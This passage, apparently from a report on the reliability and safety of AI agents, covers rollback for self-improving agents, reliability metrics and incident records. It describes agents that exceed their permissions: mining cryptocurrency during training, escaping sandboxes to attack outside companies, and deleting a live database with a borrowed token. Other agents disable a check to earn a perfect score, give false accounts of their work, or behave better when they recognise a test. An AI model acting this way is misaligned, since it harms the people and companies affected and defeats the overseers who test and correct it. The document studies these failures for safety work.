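*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* also tests a remedy called validated rollback. When the current program fails and no new proposal passes, the system runs the current tests on its earlier versions and switches to one that passes, or pauses if none does.

The researchers compared this rule with others in 288 matched histories covering four kinds of permission task and three models. With validated rollback, all 288 ended with a fully correct program, and the final programs cost on average 43.5% less to run than the originals. Always editing the latest version, with only partial testing in the first three rounds, saved 60.9%, but only 193 histories ended with a correct program. Some of the extra saving came from skipping checks that the program needed to make.

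Validated rollback is better suited to programs that do a lot of work between updates. If each new program handles only one batch of work before the next revision, the tests use more resources than the improvements save. With 100 batches per revision, the total resources used are about 65% of what the original program would have needed.

The option to pause is necessary because sometimes no old version works. In another experiment, the researchers introduced a new requirement that made every program in 24 histories invalid, including the originals. The model produced a correct program within one round in 23 histories and within two rounds in the other. Pausing prevented one round of unsafe operation that the usual rule would have allowed. The benefit was small only because the model repaired the programs quickly, and a customer who needs the service may consider a pause harmful.

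These are small programs with exact rules, a correct starting version and reliable tests. The results were less clear in simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. After a customer withdrew permission and the conversation moved on, agents sometimes still proposed the forbidden action, but they did so about as often before six rounds of self-improvement as afterwards. When four unrelated exchanges followed the withdrawal, it happened in 42 of 224 cases before self-improvement and 40 after. The permission experiments show convincingly how a fault can persist, but they don't show that self-improvement usually makes agents ignore permissions.

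### Whether small, revertible changes are safe

These experiments support Steunebrink's view that an agent should be able to undo any change it makes to itself, but they give little reason to think that a change is safe because it is small and reversible. The saved permission was a small edit, and the coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of harmful requests had only added notes to its memory.

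Reverting a bad change is possible only after a person or another program notices that it was bad. The refund agent received positive feedback for its bad change, so rating the change over time, another of Steunebrink's conditions, would have entrenched it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that had disabled the measure likewise received a perfect score, which counted in its favour. The difficulty dates back at least to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the bad rules by hand.

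A restored version also has to work under current conditions. For each of 72 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the most recent program that had passed every test before the rules changed. Under the new rules, 37 of these programs were fully correct, 20 were unsafe and 15 made other errors, so an operator who simply restored the last approved version would have chosen a faulty program almost half the time. Restoring the original program would have been better in this experiment, but in the other experiment a new requirement made even the original programs invalid.

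After that, the system still has to switch programs. It failed to do so in the 22 histories where the archive held an unused correct program. Retesting the program that the model edits next did not help, because the system was running a different one. The system had to retest the program that it was about to run.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent that can change how it improves itself may alter the procedures for auditing and rollback. In an experiment they describe, researchers contaminated a self-improving system's practice tasks with web servers that had untrusted security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. More practice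 won't necessarily remove a bad lesson if the practice never penalises it. The safest arrangement is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which the agent cannot modify the archive or the rules for using it.

Even a perfect rollback restores only the agent. If the agent has sent a company's passwords to an outside server, the company still has to replace every password it sent.

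## How unpredictability is measured

Operators who retest an agent after an update usually count how many tasks it completes, which tells them little about its failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by putting files in the wrong folder, and the other fails by permanently deleting shared documents. To tell such agents apart, the researchers looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power certify their equipment, and chose four properties to measure:

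- **Consistency:** does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task?
- **Robustness:** does it still succeed when something small changes?
- **Predictability:** does it know when it is likely to fail?
- **Safety:** how much harm do its failures do?

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

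### Repeating the same task

Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.64, and a success rate of 0.5 gives 0, the lowest possible score. The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails nine times in ten also gets 0.64, and one that always fails gets a perfect 1. If an agent empties pg_xlog in four trials out of ten, its consistency is only 0.04. If it does so in all ten, its consistency is 1.

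The measure is still useful because it separates agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of 100 tasks. The first completes the same 60 every time, so its operator can identify the other 40 and give them to somebody else. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task, so its operator can't predict which ones it will fail. The first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.04.

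Five attempts per task make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but five attempts can't split evenly, so it would score 0.2 on average. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Agents in ordinary use often run with this randomness on and may be less consistent.

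Even so, consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Often this is harmless, but if an agent deletes a database before copying it instead of after, the data is lost.

### Small changes to the task

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate after a change by its success rate before, and capping the result at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.75.

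Researchers tested agents under three kinds of change. They made tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. They altered formats, for example by renaming database fields or writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. Most models handled broken tools and new formats well, but their ability to handle rewording varied widely. An agent might recover from a server error but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

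In all of these tests, the old method still works once the agent gets past the disturbance, unlike in Singh and colleagues' altered terminal tasks. A high robustness score therefore doesn't show that an agent will notice when a familiar method has become wrong.

### Knowing when it will fail

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They assessed the answers in three ways:

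- **Calibration** compares stated confidence with actual success.
- **Discrimination** is how often the agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed.
- **The Brier score** combines the two. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

Suppose two agents each complete seven tasks out of ten. The first reports 70% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its operator can't tell from these reports which three tasks failed. The second reports 95% confidence on each success and 30% on each failure. It is less well calibrated, with an average gap of 12.5 points between confidence and results, but its operator can find every failure by checking the low-confidence tasks. The second agent also has the better Brier score, 0.03 against 0.21.

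Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks, newer models are therefore better at estimating how often they fail, but not at predicting which tasks they will fail. This is a further problem for plans that rely on an agent to judge when to ask a mentor.

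Another limitation is that the agents were asked about their confidence after finishing the task. Doubt expressed at that point can prompt somebody to check a refund, but it comes too late if the agent has just emptied PostgreSQL's pg_xlog directory. These results don't establish whether agents would be equally good judges before acting.

### Weighing the harm

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each task and look for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. A violation of low severity has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If an agent commits several in one task, only the worst counts. The score is

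safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

An agent that makes four trivial errors in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that makes one error in 100 tasks, but destroys a company's only database in doing so, also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Few companies would consider those two agents equally safe. Because the maximum weight is 1, the scale also gives a lost database the same weight as a disaster that affects a whole society.

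Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety. In their tests, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

### Two years of progress

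Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily, but the overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. That score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a problem in more ways.

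These findings come from two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, so other agents may behave differently. One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that an agent that never fails is automatically consistent, so developers could just keep making agents more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be consistent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

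### Easy questions asked many times

The best models are now close to perfect on easy questions, so these questions can be used to measure how much unreliability remains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers collected six answers to each question from each model and used them to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

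The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Weaker models fell much further:

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

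Some drop is inevitable when a model has 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had an independent 97.8% chance of being right each time, it would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so repeating a question hardly ever changed the result. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same figures were 83.6% and 52.6%.

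Testers can miss a blind spot if they try only some versions of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts. All the models together made only 11 errors on the other three versions combined.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how many people would get 16 right in a row. The models answered without tools, so a wrong answer could not damage anything.

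### Random and systematic errors

As models improve, their remaining errors might be mostly random, varying from one attempt to the next, or mostly systematic, like GPT-6.2 Astra's blind spots. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out by splitting a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

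Researchers gave several models from 2025 science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts still had a substantially larger random share of errors, although they were about as accurate.

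Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern, because its questions are easy and the strongest model's answers hardly vary.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point on a surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course.

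Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AIs fail on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, blunders would be a bigger part of the danger than Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the evidence for this prediction is limited. Variance, the random part of the error, can fall even as its share of the total rises. For example, if bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, the random share rises from 50% to 80%.

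Their tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think their models' training objectives were badly specified for those tasks. They warn that systematic error could come to dominate where an objective is badly specified. For example, the agent rewarded only for free disk space might delete the customers' archive more reliably as it became more capable.

Repetition can help with random errors. When the researchers averaged several answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. An operator could ask an agent for ten independent plans and act only if they agree. That would often stop an agent that empties pg_xlog in four trials out of ten. It wouldn't stop an agent that consistently mistakes the directory's contents for old messages, because all ten plans would contain the same error. The operator also has to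 compare the plans before the agent acts, because deleting files from a live directory can't be repeated and averaged.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test in which nothing goes wrong may still contain signs of what will happen in wider use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for these signs in each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test even though one has a one in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one in a billion chance.

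The forecast works as follows:

1. Testers estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a small test. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for some behaviours, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. They take the ten queries with the highest values of p and convert each value into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.
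4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect in real use.

Suppose the highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). In a test of only 100 queries, the testers would expect a maximum of roughly one in a million. A tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A behaviour that was almost impossible to see in the test may therefore appear in real use.

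Jones and colleagues tried this on queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

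An error of a factor of ten is large when a single failure can't be undone, but a rough warning is much better than none. The method depends heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the test, and it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. It is also harder to apply to agents, because estimating the chance that an agent will delete a database after 200 steps may require running the whole task many times on a disposable server, whereas a model's chance of writing a certain word takes only a moment to calculate.

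### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Testers often have only a count of failures, and the count may be zero. Suppose an agent gets through 300 independent trials without a disaster. If it had a 1% chance of causing one in each trial, the chance of a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate might be zero, but 300 trials can't show that. If it is just under 1%, an operator who gives the agent 1,000 tasks should expect nearly ten disasters.

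More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One agent would need more than 340,000 years to complete those hours, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

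Small tests can miss failures that are not rare. In one cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the same challenge 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the institute had done only five runs, it would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no such actions.

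Testers also have to notice the failures. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth. A search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. If testers notice only half of an agent's failures, 300 trials with no observed failures give an upper limit of about 2% on its failure rate, instead of 1%.

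### When the calculation no longer holds

The 1% limit assumes that every trial tests the same agent, that the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet in real use, and that it behaves in them as it would in real use. An inexperienced or self-improving agent can easily violate all three.

The agent may change between trials. Suppose it updates itself after every 30 trials, so that the 300 trials cover ten versions. Only the last 30 trials tested the current version, and if it never failed in them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10%. If the agent updates itself after every trial, the current version has passed only one, and the upper limit is 95%. Results from earlier versions count only if someone can show that the updates did not change the relevant behaviour. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test evidence can become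 invalid whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it consults. They recommend that engineers record every update a self-improving system keeps and test the system again, as they would after repairing a machine.

Tests can miss failures in new situations even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 2% of an agent's real tasks involve old database servers that the test left out, and the agent causes a disaster in half of those tasks. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but it could pass a million trials on newer servers. Testers who run one task 300 times learn a lot about that task but little about the next one, as the family of questions with one difficult version illustrates. They could include more unusual situations, but only those they think of or can generate automatically.

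An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test. If an agent recognises 290 of its 300 trials as tests and is always careful in those, only the other ten show how it behaves when it believes its actions are real. Ten trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 26% on its failure rate in that situation, and the testers may not know which ten they were.

It is hard to know how much awareness of being tested affects current results. AISI and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training,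 but there is no such assurance if it came from awareness of the test.

### A judgement based on limited abilities

Testers who can't show that a model would never attempt something terrible may still be able to show that it would fail. The most detailed recent dispute about this concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

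METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

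METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the publication process did not change the review's conclusions. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and still judged the risk to be low, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic's veto power made the verdict more favourable.

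METR's reasoning resembles the claim by Bieger and colleagues that a beginner is safe because of what it can't do yet, and it too barely addresses blunders. The conclusion also applies only until the models become more capable. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that they might recognise tests more often.

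Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the risk that AI might take over the work of improving AI. METR had access to much more private information this time. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

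## What agents have done in training, testing and use

Incident records describe what some agents have already done, whereas measurements and forecasts concern what agents might do. One of the most instructive cases happened while the agent was still in training.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an open-source language model that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained to work as an agent, mainly on programming tasks. The model first learned from about 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of programming material and recorded agent behaviour. Later it practised by reinforcement learning, running commands and code in a sandbox and receiving a score for each episode.

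*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how this practice went wrong. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It also found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

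In one case, an agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have given somebody remote access to a company server. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The agent had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary to complete its tasks.

A firewall monitors network traffic regardless of the agent's score, so it makes sense that the firewall gave the first warning rather than the training metrics. If an episode's score depends only on whether the agent's code passes its tests, also mining cryptocurrency doesn't affect the score, which can rise smoothly throughout.

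The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning in which the agent used its tools as a means to some other end. This is plausible for the network connections, since an agent might look for a file or program that would help with its task. It is less plausible for the mining, which doesn't help with a programming task. The agent may just have been trying things it had seen in its training material. The question remains open because the team didn't report how many episodes were involved or what scores they received.

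In response, the team built practice tasks with hidden temptations and paired them with examples of how to complete them safely. One code-editing task, for instance, nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. Such training covers the dangers its designers think of, but nobody on the team had thought of mining until firewall alerts revealed it.

### Tests that reached real systems

Agents have also left their sandboxes during tests. The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the investigations that followed. Some agents had received impossible tasks. They looked for a way to cheat through an internal service that the sandboxes shared, where they noticed other agents. One agent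 opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and credentials.

Testing one agent alone would have missed this danger, because the message board changed what hundreds of agents did. Wang and colleagues tested that step in a harmless offline copy with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When the agents' settings listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it, although nobody had told them to use it. When the same line of the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted anything. The experiment didn't reproduce the attack, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

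On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environments online.

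Anthropic's September assessment added the fourth incident, which the company's first search had missed. AI agents had carried out that search, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so AI systems can evidently miss other systems' mistakes when they look for them.

In the cases the September assessment covers, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking included in Anthropic's public models, as is standard in such tests. An agent that believes a false description of its surroundings is inexperienced in an important sense, even if it knows a lot about computers. But the false description only partly excuses the models' behavior, given the recklessness that Anthropic found.

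A separate incident shows that repairing the sandbox would not have been enough. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

These accounts come largely from companies describing their own failures. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

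### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The best source for checking his account is Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database and received the agent's request. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main events.

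The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says that it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let its holder delete anything in the company's account.

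The agent used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups were deleted with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway doesn't give a time, but it agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible confession from the record of what happened. Still, a wrong guess about the volume fits the known events better than a wish to do harm.

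The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS got all its data back. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case of events such as a fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab writes that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable to the customer.

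Some records of the incident still give the earlier version. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which an AI system wrote, lists "significant data loss". The entry under the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* heading gives the date as 24 April, which agrees with Crane's account. A researcher who read only Crane's first post would count the case as a permanent loss. The deletion was reversible, although neither Crane nor the agent knew of a way to restore the data. Restoring it could not undo the disruption to the rental businesses that Saturday.

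Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token. Crane says every Railway token had complete power over the account and customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The older route the agent used had no delay, but Railway has since added one.

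The agent made a beginner's mistake, but a human beginner without access to the live system could have made the same wrong guess without doing harm. The damage occurred only because the wrong guess was combined with an overly powerful token and the lack of a delay. A more knowledgeable agent would have removed only the first of these causes.

### How often coding agents do lasting damage

To estimate how often such things happen, researchers need not just single cases but records of ordinary work, including the times when nothing went wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They found 14,789 in public software projects, where developers had saved their conversations using a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to make their sessions public.

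The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. They counted an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. GPT-5.4 then checked the evidence for each episode and discarded nearly half, leaving 16,118. Human experts examined a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. In 8.4%, the agent caused damage that was easy to repair. Eleven episodes (0.07%) fell into the most severe class, damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent ignored an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

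The 0.07% is a share of the episodes, not of the sessions. The 11 episodes can have occurred in at most 11 sessions, or about one in 1,870. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high. Classification errors may matter more than this sampling error. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human experts about how severe the damage was in only 64% of a test sample. If just one in 200 of the 1,361 cases it classed as "easily reversed" were actually severe, there would be about seven additional severe cases.

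In 36% of the episodes, the agent failed to follow an instruction that it had clearly received. Inexperience was a less common problem. In 11%, the agent acted before it had learned enough about the project, much like the agent that emptied pg_xlog. The researchers couldn't determine the cause in another 27%, so inexperience may have played a part in some of those.

Developers prevented much of the possible damage. In the minority of conversations that showed whether the problem was solved, the agent needed a correction from the developer 91% of the time and corrected itself without help only 3% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore warn that the low rate of damage isn't evidence that the agents are safe by themselves. Agents that work from a text terminal tend to receive larger tasks with less supervision. When they did damage, it affected outside services in 7.8% of cases, compared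 with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. The two groups included different agents doing different work, so supervision may explain only part of the gap.

### Collections of failures that people reported

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on the public pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. They used votes from three language models to pick out 789 issues that might concern safety. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 of these as real failures during ordinary work and rated 326 of the failures (nearly 60%) as high or critical in severity.

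A critical failure on their scale causes immediate and irreversible harm, though not necessarily a large amount of it. In one example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, erasing 23 days of someone's work. In another, a developer asked an agent to set up a database for a small project. The agent chose an expensive one meant for large companies, which the developer discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill. A high rating covers severe failures that people can repair with a lot of work. Data loss occurred in 170 of the 547 cases. In 134, agents ran destructive commands without permission. None of the 185 research papers the two researchers reviewed had covered this type of failure.

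In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of file-related problems with 13 agent programs. Issue pages supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

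Among the real harms and demonstrated attacks for which the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable. The loss was total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%. A further 31% of cases were easy to repair, and 29% took considerable effort. Some of the losses may have become recoverable after the victims wrote their reports, as PocketOS's experience suggests. Others could not, such as when an agent reveals a password to a stranger, because restoring a backup doesn't make the password secret again.

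Many of the agents didn't notice what they had done. Among cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent meant to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the symbol also stands for that directory.

The widest collection is the one that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled from 17 kinds of source, including court records, security notices and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged duplicate reports of the same event, and kept 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Real people or organisations suffered harm in 184 of them, or 38%. But that average conceals enormous differences between the ways in which an event became public:

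| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The share of registry records with real harm would have fallen if security researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, although no agent would have become safer. The mix of sources can also exaggerate the danger of autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those with simple assistants and 54% of those with fully autonomous agents, but the records on autonomous agents contain many more real-world failures and fewer demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures for the full registry as though every group had the same mix of sources, the share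 with real harm was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) ranked 1,161 public issues about three coding agents, made decisions on 106 of them, and reconstructed 30 episodes. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the agent's action began. People noticed during the action in nine episodes, after the action but before it had further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16.

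The zero is less alarming than it sounds, because it follows almost automatically from how Yan chose the episodes. Yan included an episode only if an agent's action, or a change to a control, had real consequences. If a developer refuses a proposed command because it would delete the wrong folder, there is usually no consequence and so no episode. Yan also read the best-documented reports first, and says that the counts don't show how often anything happens.

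In 17 of the 30 reconstructed episodes, a safeguard worked as its makers had built it, but the user trusted it without being able to see what it covered. One person had written safety rules for certain folders, but the rules loaded only if the agent opened a file in a particular way. The agent used a different method and corrupted a file. Only three episodes involved a safeguard that failed to do what the user correctly understood it was meant to do. In one of them, a developer banned an agent from deleting branches (separate lines of work in a project), checked that the ban was active, and then watched the agent delete one twice.

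### Why the rates differ so much

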